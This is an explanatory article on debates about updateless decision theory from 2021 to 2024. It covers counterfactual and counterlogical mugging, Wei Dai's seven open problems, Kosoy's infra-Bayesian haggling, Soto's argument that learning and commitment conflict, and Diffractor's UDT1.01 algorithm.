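# Updateless decision theory and the problem of learning, 2021 to 2024

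## Updateless decision theory and the problems Wei Dai listed in 2023

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it observed anything, even when a later observation makes following the plan look like a loss. Wei Dai proposed it in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Most later work on UDT has appeared there or on the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical research. Between 2021 and 2024, people working on UDT debated whether such an agent can learn, either from observation or just by thinking for longer.

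### Counterfactual mugging

A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100 and you get nothing in return. On tails, it gives you $1,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin has come up heads, and you have to decide whether to pay.

This is counterfactual mugging, with figures used by Martín Soto, a UDT researcher. Before the toss, someone committed to paying has a half chance of losing $100 and a half chance of gaining $1,000, for an expected gain of $450. Someone who will refuse expects to gain nothing. With these stakes, committing to pay is better as long as the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. Once the coin lands heads, though, you can no longer get the $1,000, and paying only loses you $100.

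Two theories dominate academic work on such choices. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks an agent's options by their effects. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks them by how good an outcome you would expect on learning that the agent had chosen them. The theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the second box behind. Leaving the thousand is strong evidence that the closed box contains the million but has no effect on its contents, so EDT favours taking only the closed box and CDT favours taking both.

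CDT and EDT agents act alike in counterfactual mugging. Before the coin toss, both would make a binding promise to pay, because the promise causes better prospects and is also evidence of them. After the coin lands heads, both assign tails a probability of zero. Paying can then neither cause them to receive the $1,000 nor be evidence that they will, so they keep their money unless they are already bound to pay. Both are therefore dynamically inconsistent, meaning that their earlier selves would sometimes overrule their later selves if they could.

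UDT restores dynamic consistency by changing what the agent evaluates. Its prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before taking in the evidence. A branch is one of the ways things could have gone according to that prior, such as the coin landing heads. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations. An ordinary, "updateful" agent that has observed *o* picks the action *a* with the highest value of

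Σ P(*w* | *o*) · U(*w*, *a*),

where the sum runs over branches *w* and U is the agent's utility. A UDT agent picks the policy π with the highest value of

Σ P(*w*) · U(*w*, π)

and then does whatever π lays down for *o*. The observation still settles which line of the policy applies. It never changes the weights.

In the mugging, a policy of paying on heads scores $450 and a policy of refusing scores zero, both before and after the toss. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, held that the theory is little more than choosing the strategy with the greatest expected utility under the prior, not the posterior. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, from the same year, applies the rule to the mugging. The heads and tails universes start with equal weight, and learning which one you are in does not change the weights.

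*Two Types of Updatelessness* points out that the gain, oddly, goes to other possible selves, who the person handing over the $100 no longer believes exist.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory (FDT) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Dai describes FDT as MIRI's variant of UDT. In both theories, the agent chooses as though its choice determined the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs.

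### Seven open problems

In September 2023 Dai wrote that MIRI had perhaps made a mistake in presenting FDT as a clear advance. He thought academic philosophers might have been more interested to hear that this line of work had made decision theory more puzzling, because the field now had a whole collection of open problems instead of one major one, Newcomb's. He was "really not sure" that UDT was even on the right track, and he listed seven difficulties.

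1. Humans seem to have indexical values, meaning values that refer to whoever holds them, such as wanting *this* copy of me to do well. Such values do not survive reflection intact, and UDT leaves them out by construction, so what should a human do about them? (Dai has since added that a UDT agent may value its copies unequally, so long as the weights never shift with what it observes.)
2. Agents can gain by binding themselves before they learn what others will do. These commitment races extend into reasoning itself, and the obvious remedy, being updateless about one's own reasoning, is hard to make work.
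3. Anthropic reasoning concerns what to conclude from being the particular observer one is. Under UDT, rival approaches to it turn into rival preferences. Is that right, and where would the preferences come from?
4. A few CDT agents hidden in a population of UDT agents can do better than the UDT agents. Dai calls this case 2TDT-1CDT.
5. Game theory among UDT agents is generally more confusing than anything CDT agents have to deal with.
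6. A UDT agent knows its own source code and can treat the link between its decisions and other agents' as a mathematical question. Humans have no such access to themselves.
7. The theory needs an account of what would follow if an algorithm gave an output that it does not in fact give. It is unclear how to define this, and whether any definition leads to sensible decisions.

Several of these problems depend on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what a person already knows but that the person has not yet worked out. For example, the trillionth digit of pi can be computed without any new evidence, but someone who has not computed it can reasonably put the chance that it is even at 50%. The standard formal tool is the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer. Soto replied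 to Dai that he and Abram Demski had spent some months building UDT agents out of logical inductors and had run into several of the listed problems.

The Sleeping Beauty problem illustrates the entry on anthropics. Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice, with no memory of the first waking, if it lands tails. Philosophers disagree about whether her probability for tails on waking should be a half or two thirds. Under UDT she only has to decide how to bet. Suppose that at each waking she can buy a ticket that pays $1 on tails. If she cares about her total winnings, she should pay up to 67 cents. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, she should pay up to 50 cents. UDT thus turns the dispute about probability into one about what she wants. In another comment, Dai said that the approach seems to "work" but leaves unexplained why we are who and where we are.

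By the time he wrote the list, Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory and moved to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. As far as he knew, nobody had a definitive solution to any of the seven problems, and most were "wide open". In a comment underneath, he withdrew some of the blame he had placed on MIRI, because he had not objected when its researchers sent him their drafts. He said UDT had looked like a clear advance in the early days. It seemed to deal with anthropic reasoning (which had first led him to updateless ideas), counterfactual mugging, cooperation with a psychological twin, and Newcomb's problem all at once, and nobody knew then that its own open problems would stay open for so long.

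Academic philosophers had been slower to see an advance. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) published his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which the journal had rejected. He wanted to explain why the theory struggled to gain a hearing and why he thought it was wrong. Parts of UDT also had precedents that its supporters had overlooked or forgotten. Dai has since accepted that Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, published in 2010, looks equivalent to an updateless CDT or EDT. Unlike UDT, Meacham's theory does not treat the agent as an algorithm.

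### When the causal agent does better

Dai's fourth problem bears on the main argument for adopting UDT. Its name comes from a three-player version with two followers of timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, and one follower of CDT. The arithmetic is simpler with a larger population.

In an example with illustrative numbers, ten agents meet in random pairs to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If one agent defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Nine of the agents follow UDT and one follows CDT. Everybody knows this, but nobody can tell which agent is which.

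The UDT agents reason that they will all make the same decision. If they cooperate, each has an eight in nine chance of meeting another UDT agent and getting 2, and a one in nine chance of meeting the causal agent and getting 0, for an average of 16/9, or about 1.78. If they all defect, each gets 1, so they cooperate. The causal agent takes its partner's move as fixed, defects because that is better against either move, and gets 3.

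The case troubles Dai because it undermines the argument that any agent able to rewrite itself would move towards UDT, which had been important support for the theory. The argument draws on cases like counterfactual mugging, where a causal agent that expects the mugging would want to become the sort of agent that pays. The causal agent in this population has no reason to become more like UDT. If it converted, there would be ten UDT agents, all cooperating, and its payoff would fall from 3 to 2. Dai also thinks the case can't be dismissed as contrived, unlike a story about a powerful being that punishes agents just for using UDT.

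One commenter did not think this was a serious problem, arguing that it is always an advantage when others think their choices are correlated with yours and you know they aren't, just as it is an advantage to be able to cheat undetected. This describes the mechanism fairly, but the comparison with cheating overstates the deception. Dai told another critic that nobody is being fooled, because the UDT agents know that a causal agent is present, have the right degree of uncertainty about who it is, and still find cooperation worthwhile.

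Another commenter attributed the advantage to group size. If two groups each agree on a strategy that maximises their own average score, and one group is much smaller, the smaller will defect, the larger will cooperate, and the smaller will come out ahead. On this view the UDT agents do worse because they belong to a large group whose welfare they look after, not because of their decision theory. Dai answered that the case is not symmetrical, because a lone UDT agent among nine causal ones gains nothing from being rare. Everyone defects and everyone gets 1. The commenter replied that symmetry returns if both groups can coordinate internally and each cares only for its own members. Dai doubted that "caring" was the right description, since a TDT agent would willingly attack another if it could do so without consequences for itself.

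In a variation of this problem, the right choice under UDT depends on what the agents knew at the start. Suppose all ten follow UDT, but nine sit in blue rooms and one in a red room. The agent in the red room might reason that it belongs to a tiny minority, defect, and collect 3 as the causal agent did, but this works only if the room colours were part of the agents' priors. If they learned their colours later, they should choose the policy that looked best beforehand. With the payoffs above, defecting in red rooms averages 1.9 per agent and cooperating everywhere averages 2, so the agent in the red room should cooperate. A causal agent would defect in either case, and would still defect if its kind were the majority. One commenter in the thread concluded that CDT seems more "evolutionarily stable" than UDT.

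The replies explain well enough where the extra payoff comes from. None of them gives the causal agent a reason to convert.

### Kosoy's answer: agents that haggle

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, objected to the words "wide open". She argued that her own research programme had made a lot of progress since people first noticed these problems, and that this progress had tended to vindicate UDT. She meant that the intuition behind UDT, and what it recommends in many particular cases, had turned out to be largely justified, not that any of the old formal versions was correct.

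She developed her framework, infra-Bayesianism, with Alex Appel. AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, introduced it as a way to act well when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the agent can consider, or when the environment can simulate the agent and reward or punish it for what it is going to do. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* entry places it within the theory of imprecise probability. A hypothesis in this framework can be incomplete. For example, it may give a set of probability distributions for the next observation without specifying which is correct, and the agent then plans for the worst of them. This suits games, where an agent cannot build a complete model of an opponent as complicated as itself.

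Kosoy traced all seven problems to two pieces of unfinished work. One was an awkward feature of her theory of agents as physical systems, the "monotonicity principle". If it applied to humans, they would seem to have to accept that experiences worse than death do not matter, and that among several copies of a person only the best-off one counts. Kosoy disliked that conclusion, and thought that a change to the mathematics might remove it or that humans might not be agents of this type.

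The other piece was "infra-Bayesian haggling", which was unpublished at the time. A later post, *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, expands a draft of Kosoy's and describes the procedure for games that the same players repeat indefinitely. Each agent has a list of hypotheses about how the others behave, and values each one by the payoff the agent could guarantee itself if the hypothesis were true. The agent starts with the most valuable hypothesis and plays the best strategy for it. When the others do something that the hypothesis rules out, the agent drops it and moves on to a less valuable one. In effect, all the agents start with high demands and lower them until their demands are compatible.

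In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both agents begin by defecting, each hoping to get a payoff of 3 because the other cooperates anyway. Both soon learn that the other won't. If they lower their demands at about the same pace, they plausibly settle into mutual cooperation. If one lowers its demands slightly faster, it probably ends up always cooperating with a partner that sometimes defects. If one lowers its demands much faster, the most likely result is mutual defection.

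On 2TDT-1CDT, Kosoy first told Dai that three haggling agents with the same prior would all cooperate, while agents with different priors might reach some other Pareto-efficient outcome (one where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off), such as two cooperating and one defecting. She added that no prior is best everywhere, and no theory could be. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Any sane agent swerves when facing a rock, but two copies of an ideal agent would have to split the wins, so the rock does better than the ideal agent. Dai was not satisfied with that comparison, because a rock is not a decision theory and his puzzle was about which theory an agent would choose to adopt. He asked how a causal agent would pick its prior when it switched to haggling, and why the result would be two cooperators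 and a defector.

While writing her answer, Kosoy found and acknowledged that some of her thinking had been confused and some of her earlier claims were wrong. Three identical hagglers do all cooperate. If one lowers its demands very slowly while the other two lower theirs together and faster, the slow one defects and the other two cooperate. If all three lower their demands at very different speeds, all three may defect, which is inefficient. With more than two players, even identical agents in a symmetrical game can miss an efficient outcome. The later post gives a simple asymmetrical example in which Alice, Bob and Charlie each name a demand from 1 to 3. The combinations (3, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 3) pay out as named. If Alice and Bob both demand 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets nothing. Every other combination pays nothing. All three start at 3, lower their demands together, and stop when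 Alice and Bob settle on 2, although (3, 3, 1) would have been better for all three.

Her corrected account does address Dai's worry. She modelled self-modification as slow learning about which fast learning method to use, and argued that a causal agent in the three-player game would have at least one kind of haggling available that leaves it no worse off than CDT. It could therefore convert without loss, provided it became a stubborn enough haggler. However, if every player chooses its haggling style this way, the conflict recurs in the choice between stubborn and yielding styles. That choice is much like a game of chicken, and the theory does not determine who should give way.

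Dai found this plausible if the mathematics worked out, but it barely changed his overall opinion. In his experience, philosophical approaches often look close to a solution until new problems appear, and Kosoy's was at an early stage. Some people who had studied its details were less optimistic than she was. He would also be dissatisfied if the choice of prior turned out to be subjective or arbitrary. Kosoy replied that the choice is clearly subjective, because every prior does well in some worlds and badly in others, and asked what this account was missing.

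His caution about haggling has held up. The later post proves that a sufficiently patient single agent gets at least about the payoff that a hypothesis on its list guarantees, if that hypothesis is true and the agent can always recover from a failed experiment. The post's claims about where several hagglers end up are informal arguments and conjectures. Kosoy, who guided the writing of the post, said in a review of it that the central argument for convergence was not yet even a rigorous conjecture, and that "the jury is still very much out".

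### Agents that do not know their own source code

Dai has asked several times how UDT applies to people. He built it around algorithms because he saw no other way to make decisions well defined. In the 2009 post, the agent has its source code S and an input X, and it considers what would follow if S returned one output rather than another on X. That question is at least potentially precise. Dai thinks the consequences of a physical system doing something else are harder to specify, since even a superintelligence could not know every detail of itself as a physical object. But humans have no S to reason about. Dai concedes that this makes him somewhat suspicious of the algorithmic view, although he does not see how the physical view helps.

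Some people who have discussed these problems with Wei Dai think he asks for too much precision. One was content to leave "decision" vague and ask what to expect given that one's brain goes through the process one calls deciding. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* is more hopeful about human cooperation. It argues that two people in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can cooperate if they share just the part of their minds that makes this one decision, even if they aren't copies of each other, and that such overlaps occur in real life.

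Dai's best guess is that there is very little of this correlation between humans. If so, theories like UDT and FDT have much the same implications for people as CDT. He says that in practice he relies mostly on standard game theory and common-sense ethics. He is undecided about what a person should do in counterfactual mugging, but he is more certain that people should build AIs that pay.

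## Martín Soto's argument that learning and commitment conflict

In counterlogical mugging, a variant of counterfactual mugging, the predictor replaces the coin flip with a fact that nobody has worked out yet, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks you for $100, as it would after heads. An even digit counts as tails. To show that the game isn't rigged, the predictor can ask you for a random number before you know what you are playing and use the digit at that position.

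Before you calculate the digit, a policy of paying is worth $450, as it was with the coin. But this time you can find out the result just by thinking. If you are an agent that computes the digit and acts on the answer, you will refuse to pay when it is odd. The predictor can foresee that, so you also get nothing when it is even.

Yet computing things is usually useful. For example, you might also meet a quiz host who offers $300 for naming the digit's parity. Guessing would earn you $150 on average, and knowing the digit would earn you $300. If you had to choose between staying ignorant and letting all your later choices depend on the digit, knowing it would gain you $150 in the quiz and cost you $450 in the mugging. Computing it would be worthwhile only if the quiz were more than three times as likely as the mugging.

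Someone who could foresee both games exactly would not face this choice, because they could plan to use the digit in the quiz and disregard it in the mugging. Soto accepts this, but thinks agents usually don't know which situations they will meet or which facts will matter in them.

### Earlier doubts

An Alignment Forum post based on a discussion with Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, had already questioned whether counterlogical mugging makes sense. It used a relative of the logical inductor, which works like a betting market where simple programs trade shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true, and the prices serve as probabilities. Some of these traders compute pi by textbook methods, others by random sampling or under encryption. To find out what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different, the predictor has to alter that digit inside the agent's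 reasoning, and it may miss the disguised computations. The predictor could then reward one inductor and not another because of how they calculate, regardless of what they would do. The post concluded that the problem is unfair and that counterlogicals "don't exist".

One reply preserved the problem while removing the need for tampering. Before anyone can compute the digit of pi, the predictor estimates the probability that the agent will pay if it turns out odd. Once everyone can compute it, the agent receives $10 with the estimated probability if the digit is even, and may hand over $1 if it is odd. The predictor never has to simulate a world with a false digit of pi. Before the digit is known, an agent sure to pay expects to gain $4.50, and an agent sure to refuse expects nothing.

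The post also gives an example in which some learning helps even an updateless agent. A first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a second bit matches it 75% of the time. The agent will receive $2 if the second bit is 1, provided it would have paid $1 had that bit been 0. Always paying earns 50 cents on average. Looking at the first bit and paying only when it is 1 earns 62.5 cents, because the odds are then in the agent's favour. Looking helps only if the predictor keeps the first bit at its actual value when considering what the agent would have done. If the predictor changes that bit too, the agent should settle its policy before looking. The agent should therefore learn whatever the predictor holds fixed, which requires knowing what that is.

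The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a related worry in August 2021. He was sympathetic to following the policy you would have wanted to commit to, even when you know it will leave you worse off, but found it "extremely unclear" what this implies. You could judge the policy from different earlier standpoints, such as just before the predictor acted, your childhood, or some imagined state before you were born.

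### Building the agent out of logical inductors

For an agent that learns by reasoning, Carlsmith's question becomes how much mathematics to forget. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an early design that failed because it did not distinguish uncertainty about which logical theory is true from uncertainty about the results of computations.

Demski's post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* takes a more practical approach. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses it to choose a policy for how to use the output of an inductor that runs for much longer. In counterlogical mugging, the short run has not reached the digit, so the agent treats odd and even as about equally likely and chooses the policy of paying. It then pays even though the long run finds that the digit is odd. The difficulty is choosing the length of the short run, because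 the agent chooses its policy in near-total ignorance if the run is too short and already knows the digit if it is too long. Demski recommends the method as a way around several problems but expects little insight from it.

In the summer of 2023, Soto worked with Demski on a fuller solution during a research fellowship. Soto's CV lists the resulting technical report, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, with Alex Appel as the third author. They wanted an agent that would get the benefits of both learning and updatelessness. Their framework let the agent's mathematical beliefs develop over time, but left what the agent should update on as a "free parameter". Soto came to think their goal was impossible by definition.

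He has since suggested that real agents resemble a modified version of policy selection, in which a small agent sets the policy and a large agent carries it out. Both learn, but the small agent learns much more slowly. It might spend a long time recommending that muggers be paid, then eventually change its mind. In his view, any problem this approach can't solve is unsolvable in principle.

A commenter replied that the issue is when the agent uses its knowledge. An agent can have a piece of knowledge without harm as long as it doesn't use it to choose the policy, and it can apply the policy to that knowledge afterward. This is a fair correction to the idea that the agent must stay ignorant, but it leaves open how much the agent should think before it chooses.

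### The argument of February 2024

Soto set out the general case in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, posted on 8 February 2024. He was answering people who assume that superintelligent AIs will avoid conflict because they will "just be Updateless".

Soto starts from the standard results on the value of information. In an ordinary decision, free information can't lower an agent's expected utility, because the agent can always ignore it. Those results assume that nobody else is responding to how the agent uses what it learns, which is false in a mugging. Every fact the agent might learn could therefore help it act well, but could also stop it cooperating with its counterparts in other branches. This applies to the tenth digit of pi, the trillionth digit, and Fermat's Last Theorem. People have already updated on some of these facts, but there are infinitely many others they haven't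 updated on.

Soto thinks an agent can't avoid the conflict by learning everything and then deciding which information to use, because the same problem arises in that decision. If the agent's way of deciding depends on all the information, it has already lost the advantage of being updateless. In the mugging, for example, it sees that the digit is odd and decides to use that fact. If its way of deciding does not depend on the information, the agent is still being updateless about it.

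Functional decision theory (FDT) does not avoid this conflict either. It needs a prior over how the agent's computation affects other computations, and it picks the best choice under that prior at a single moment. It does not specify whether the agent should think longer before choosing. An FDT agent that is not omniscient can rush into a bad commitment if committing looks best at the time.

Others have tried to avoid the trade-off. Daniel Herrmann favours updating on everything and dropping talk of counterfactuals. The later essay *Coherent Care* opposes naive versions of that view, CDT and EDT, but leaves room for other forms of updatefulness. Diffractor's results assume that not too much information would be harmful to learn. Soto thinks open-minded updatelessness works within the trade-off without removing it.

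### The lattice of partial updatelessness

Two days later Soto published *The lattice of partial updatelessness*, which maps the positions between updating on everything and updating on nothing. He defines an agent as updating on a fact if some of its actions would have been different had the fact been different. With three facts *p*, *q* and *r*, the agent has eight possible commitments, one for each set of facts it could commit to not updating on. These range from the empty set, which is complete updatefulness, to the set of all three facts, which is complete updatelessness.

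An agent that ignores both *p* and *q* is more updateless than one that ignores only *p*. But an agent that ignores only *p* is neither more nor less updateless than one that ignores only *q*, since each responds to something the other doesn't. The options therefore form a branching structure, called a lattice, rather than a single scale.

A real agent could learn infinitely many facts, and no finite program can describe most of the possible sets of them. The agent hasn't thought of most of these facts. In practice, it has to commit to a program that sorts facts into those it will use and those it won't, while only partly knowing how the program will sort them. Studying the program first is also a way of learning, and might reveal something the agent would have preferred not to update on.

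A reader asked whether total updatelessness would mean always taking the same action. Read literally, Soto's definition implies that it would. A completely updateless driver, for example, could not stop at red lights and go at green ones. UDT as Dai defined it avoids this problem, because a policy gives an action for each observation. Soto told another commenter that a good UDT agent can choose a strategy that responds to what it sees. It can't later change its mind about which strategy was best. Much of the disagreement about his argument comes from switching between these two ideas of updatelessness.

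### A commitment race in Chicken

Soto thinks muggings will be rare but that the same trade-off is normal when agents bargain. He illustrates it with the game of Chicken. In a version with illustrative payoffs, each driver loses 10 if both go straight. If only one goes straight, that driver gains 2 and the one who swerves loses 1. If both swerve, both get 0.

Let *p* be the chance that the other driver swerves. Going straight is then worth

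2*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 10,

and swerving is worth *p* − 1. Going straight is better if *p* is above 9/11, or about 82%. Suppose both drivers put it at 90%. Each expects 0.8 from going straight and −0.1 from swerving. Both commit to going straight, and they crash.

Waiting to see what the other driver does would be the best plan if their move didn't depend on your waiting. You would go straight against a swerver and swerve otherwise, for an average of 1.7. But a driver who knows you will respond this way can go straight, and you will lose 1 every time. If waiting leads to that, committing first looks better once you think the other driver is more than 75% likely to swerve.

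You can learn about the other driver's move without seeing it, because thinking about what that driver wants is a rough simulation of them. Doing so may lead you to conclude that you ought to swerve. An agent that worries about this has a reason to commit before it thinks any further. Demski described what happens when two such agents meet as "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

One commenter did not see how updateless agents could race, since each is only discovering what its algorithm was always going to output. Soto agreed that the output is already a mathematical fact, but replied that neither agent knows it yet. If one believes that its aggression would make the other more likely to yield, it has a reason to decide early, with less thought.

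Another commenter pointed out that these commitments benefit you only if others can predict you better than chance, and that agents can make themselves unpredictable by using random numbers. Being unpredictable can help someone who wants to cheat a mugger, but it is less useful in Chicken, where a driver who has committed to going straight wants the other driver to know.

The most substantial objection came from a commenter who proposed that agents update on the results of computation but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it still pays in ordinary counterfactual mugging. It loses in counterlogical mugging, but the commenter thought this would seldom matter. Soto doubted that there is a sharp boundary between the two kinds of information, but he was more worried that other agents might not accept the same restriction if they saw an advantage in committing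 before they reasoned. The commenter asked for a bargaining example where being updateless about logic clearly helps, because Soto's cases seemed to show it leading to terrible decisions. Soto did not give one in his replies. That weakens the claim that agents need logical updatelessness, but they may still have to bargain with other agents that have adopted it.

### What Soto predicts about superintelligences

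Soto's forecast is more cautious than the title of his post. He denies that it is very likely (above 80%) that most superintelligences will converge on the same well-specified level of updatelessness, or that this level will be high. He says the same about two further claims: that they will all be able to reason from roughly the same position of ignorance, so that they can trade with agents they never interact with, and that those that do interact will easily reach Pareto-efficient outcomes without commitment races. He considers this unlikely (below 50%), but did not specify whether that figure applies to each claim or to all of them together. He later said that easy coordination between agents that interact might be one of the likelier claims.

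Soto argues that greater intelligence does not settle the question, because the task gets harder as the agents get smarter. When a Go-playing machine improves, a copy of it becomes a stronger opponent, while a human opponent stays the same. More capable agents will find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to trick each other out of a slightly larger share.

He also considers which agents would survive in the long run, and compares updateless agents to gamblers who maximise their expected wealth. If a gambler can repeatedly bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, staking everything on heads each time gives the highest expected wealth, but the chance of avoiding ruin for ten rounds is only about 0.6%. A gambler following the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth rate, would stake 20% of their wealth each time. Committing to aggression is similar to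 staking everything, because the outcome is very good if the others are timid and very bad if they aren't. Updateful agents can always choose the best reply to what the others have done, so they might last longer.

But Soto adds that updateful agents might lose most of their resources through exploitation. He does not know which effect would be stronger in AI training, among agents on Earth, or between civilisations in different galaxies. In the Chicken example, one crash is as bad as giving way ten times, so the outcome depends heavily on how often aggressive drivers meet each other. The Kelly comparison gives only a reason to doubt that evolution or training favours updatelessness.

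### Does an updateless agent need to avoid information?

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that he did not recognise updatelessness in this picture of agents that refuse to learn. He wrote that an updateless agent learns by responding to new information as its past self would have wanted. It keeps its agreement with its other branches whatever it finds out, so it doesn't need to stay ignorant unless some perverse agent would punish it just for knowing something. Such a perverse agent should lose by doing so.

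Soto completely agreed and said he had perhaps been unfair in describing updateless agents as "scared" of information. He meant that the agent must use its prior to decide whether and how its future actions will depend on what it learns. No rule for making this decision works for every prior. Agents with different priors may therefore adopt conflicting policies, and he had seen no convincing argument that superintelligences would have compatible priors.

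Yudkowsky is right about what the theory means, and Soto's first presentation invited the objection. An updateless driver can watch the other car, but watching doesn't prevent the crash in the example. Both drivers could have adopted the policy "go straight, whatever I see" because each was 90% confident that the other would yield. Each would then watch the other car approach, understand what was happening, and still go straight.

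Another commenter thought we could avoid such outcomes by building decision theories that no information can harm and that give other agents good reason to cooperate. In Chicken, the two drivers would first try to agree on a fair arrangement, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 0.5 to each. If the other driver has instead committed to going straight, you would sometimes go straight too, just often enough to make the commitment a mistake. With the payoffs above, more than one time in eight is enough, because it brings the other driver's average below 0.5. It also lowers your own average from −1 to about −2.1, so the policy hurts you badly against a driver who committed without taking it into account.

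Soto replied that if information can never harm a decision theory, then that theory never gains from binding itself, and he was fairly sure that only complete updatelessness meets this standard. The proposal also depends on the two drivers having similar ideas of fairness. If they don't, each may punish the other for asking too much. He granted that in practice much reasoning about cooperation may be safe, and that some designs may work well enough with the priors AIs are likely to have.

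The commenter then asked whether every prior would eventually lead to the best behaviour, given unlimited observations. Soto answered "certainly not", and nobody in the exchange disagreed. The commenter gave the example of an anti-Laplacian prior, under which each repetition of an event lowers the probability that it will happen again. An updateful agent with this prior gets further from the truth as it gathers evidence. An updateless agent does no better, because it uses the same prior to choose its whole policy and then follows that policy whatever it sees.

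## Diffractor's UDT1.01, an algorithm for agents with limited computation

Choosing a whole policy in advance requires a good prior and far more computing power than any real agent has. Diffractor (2024) tried to design an algorithm, UDT1.01, that would get the benefits of updatelessness with less computation. Diffractor is the forum name of Alex Appel, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy. Appel began the work to help Demski and Soto turn UDT into an algorithm with provable properties. The *UDT1.01* sequence is unfinished, and its published posts describe how the algorithm works but don't fully define it.

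### UDT1.0 and UDT1.1

The name refers to two older versions of the theory. Under UDT1.0, an agent in a given situation picks the action with the highest expected utility under its prior. Under UDT1.1, it picks a complete policy at the start and then follows it. When a reader said that UDT had always meant UDT1.1, Diffractor replied that Dai's original post contained only UDT1.0. Dai had assumed that choosing the best action in each situation would produce the best policy, until he found an apparent counterexample.

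The difference between choosing an action and choosing a policy matters when copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose someone copies you and puts the copies in rooms 1 and 2. Each copy chooses A or B, and both win $10 if their choices differ. A copy that thinks only about its own action has no reason to prefer either letter, so both may choose A. If both copies follow the policy "A in room 1, B in room 2", they always win.

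UDT1.1 finds that policy by comparing every policy, which soon becomes impossible. With |A| actions and |O| possible observations at each step, an agent that plays for *n* steps has about |A|^(|O|^*n*) policies to compare, which is doubly exponential in *n*. With two actions, two observations and five steps, the agent can face 31 situations, so it has more than two billion policies. With ten steps, the number has 308 digits.

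The agent also can't solve the problem in general by learning, because for any policy, some possible environment rewards exactly that policy and punishes every deviation. No agent can do well in all of these environments. Diffractor thinks UDT research stalled because people were implicitly trying to handle every one of them, and proposes looking for a smaller class of environments in which an agent can learn to do well.

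One objection is that finding out which environment you are in is just updating. Diffractor replies that UDT1.1 already relies on an enormous amount of information about the environment, which its users put into the prior without explaining where it came from. This is a good reply, since UDT1.1 appears to work without learning only because someone else has done the learning beforehand.

### Local affineness and influence

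Diffractor's main restriction is that the environment must be *locally affine*. A policy can assign probabilities to actions, such as a 30% chance of taking action 1 after a certain history. In a locally affine environment, the probability of each next observation after any history is a linear function of all these action probabilities, plus a constant. For example, if switching from action 0 to action 1 in one situation raises the chance of some observation by 3 percentage points, then switching half the time raises it by 1.5 points. Both amounts stay the same whatever the agent does in other situations.

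The agent then needs to know only how its actions in each situation affect every other situation. That takes about |A|·|O|^(2*n*) numbers, or 2,048 in the five-step example. It would need about 275 billion numbers to describe an environment that can respond in any way to the whole policy.

Many other environments are roughly affine near the policy the agent expects to follow, just as a curve is roughly straight near any point. Far from that policy, the approximation can give impossible probabilities, such as 110%. Diffractor calls an environment *strongly* locally affine if this never happens.

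The 3 percentage points in the example are an influence. With two actions and two observations, the *influence measure* of a history *b* gives, for every other history *b′*, how much switching the agent's action at *b′* changes what happens after *b*.

Measuring influence helps with a common worry about UDT, that an ignorant early self could fix foolish plans forever. Diffractor's rule of thumb is to compare the probability of reaching a situation with the influence of your action there. Suppose you had a 1% chance of reaching your current situation. If your action shifts the probability of your first observation by 0.1 percentage points, you should mostly choose whatever makes things go well from here. If it shifts that probability by 5 points, its effect on the first observation will probably matter more.

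In a strongly locally affine environment, the influences on any one observation can't add up to more than 1, because two policies can't differ by more than 100 percentage points in the probability they give that observation. At most 33 situations can therefore have an influence of 3 percentage points each. The limit also restricts how often the early self's preference prevails. The probabilities of all the situations whose influence on the start exceeds their own probability must add up to less than 1, so the agent should expect to meet less than one of them in its whole life.

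This rules out environments that demand one exact policy, because every action would need a large influence on the start. Such an environment is a trap for an ordinary UDT agent that has it in its prior. However much the agent observes, it can still believe that it is in a counterfactual branch and that deviating from the policy would ruin the real one. But the protection against this trap holds only on average. In a history that the agent thought very improbable, it could keep deferring to its early self indefinitely.

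Even so, local affineness does not make UDT1.0 optimal, as Diffractor shows with the Surprise Game. You can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster, which is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with the same probability *p* that you fight. Your expected utility is

0.5(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.5*p* − *p*².

The probabilities of the observations are affine in *p*, but the utility is not. Always playing safe gives a utility of 0.5, and always fighting gives 0. The best policy is to fight a quarter of the time, which gives 0.5625.

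A simple method can find this policy. The agent estimates its own chance of fighting and checks whether fighting slightly more often would help. If the estimate is below a quarter, it would help, so the agent fights. Otherwise the agent plays safe. A good predictor of the agent, such as a logical inductor, can't settle on an estimate well above or below a quarter, because the agent's actions would then contradict it. The estimates therefore stay around a quarter, and the agent fights about that often without using random numbers.

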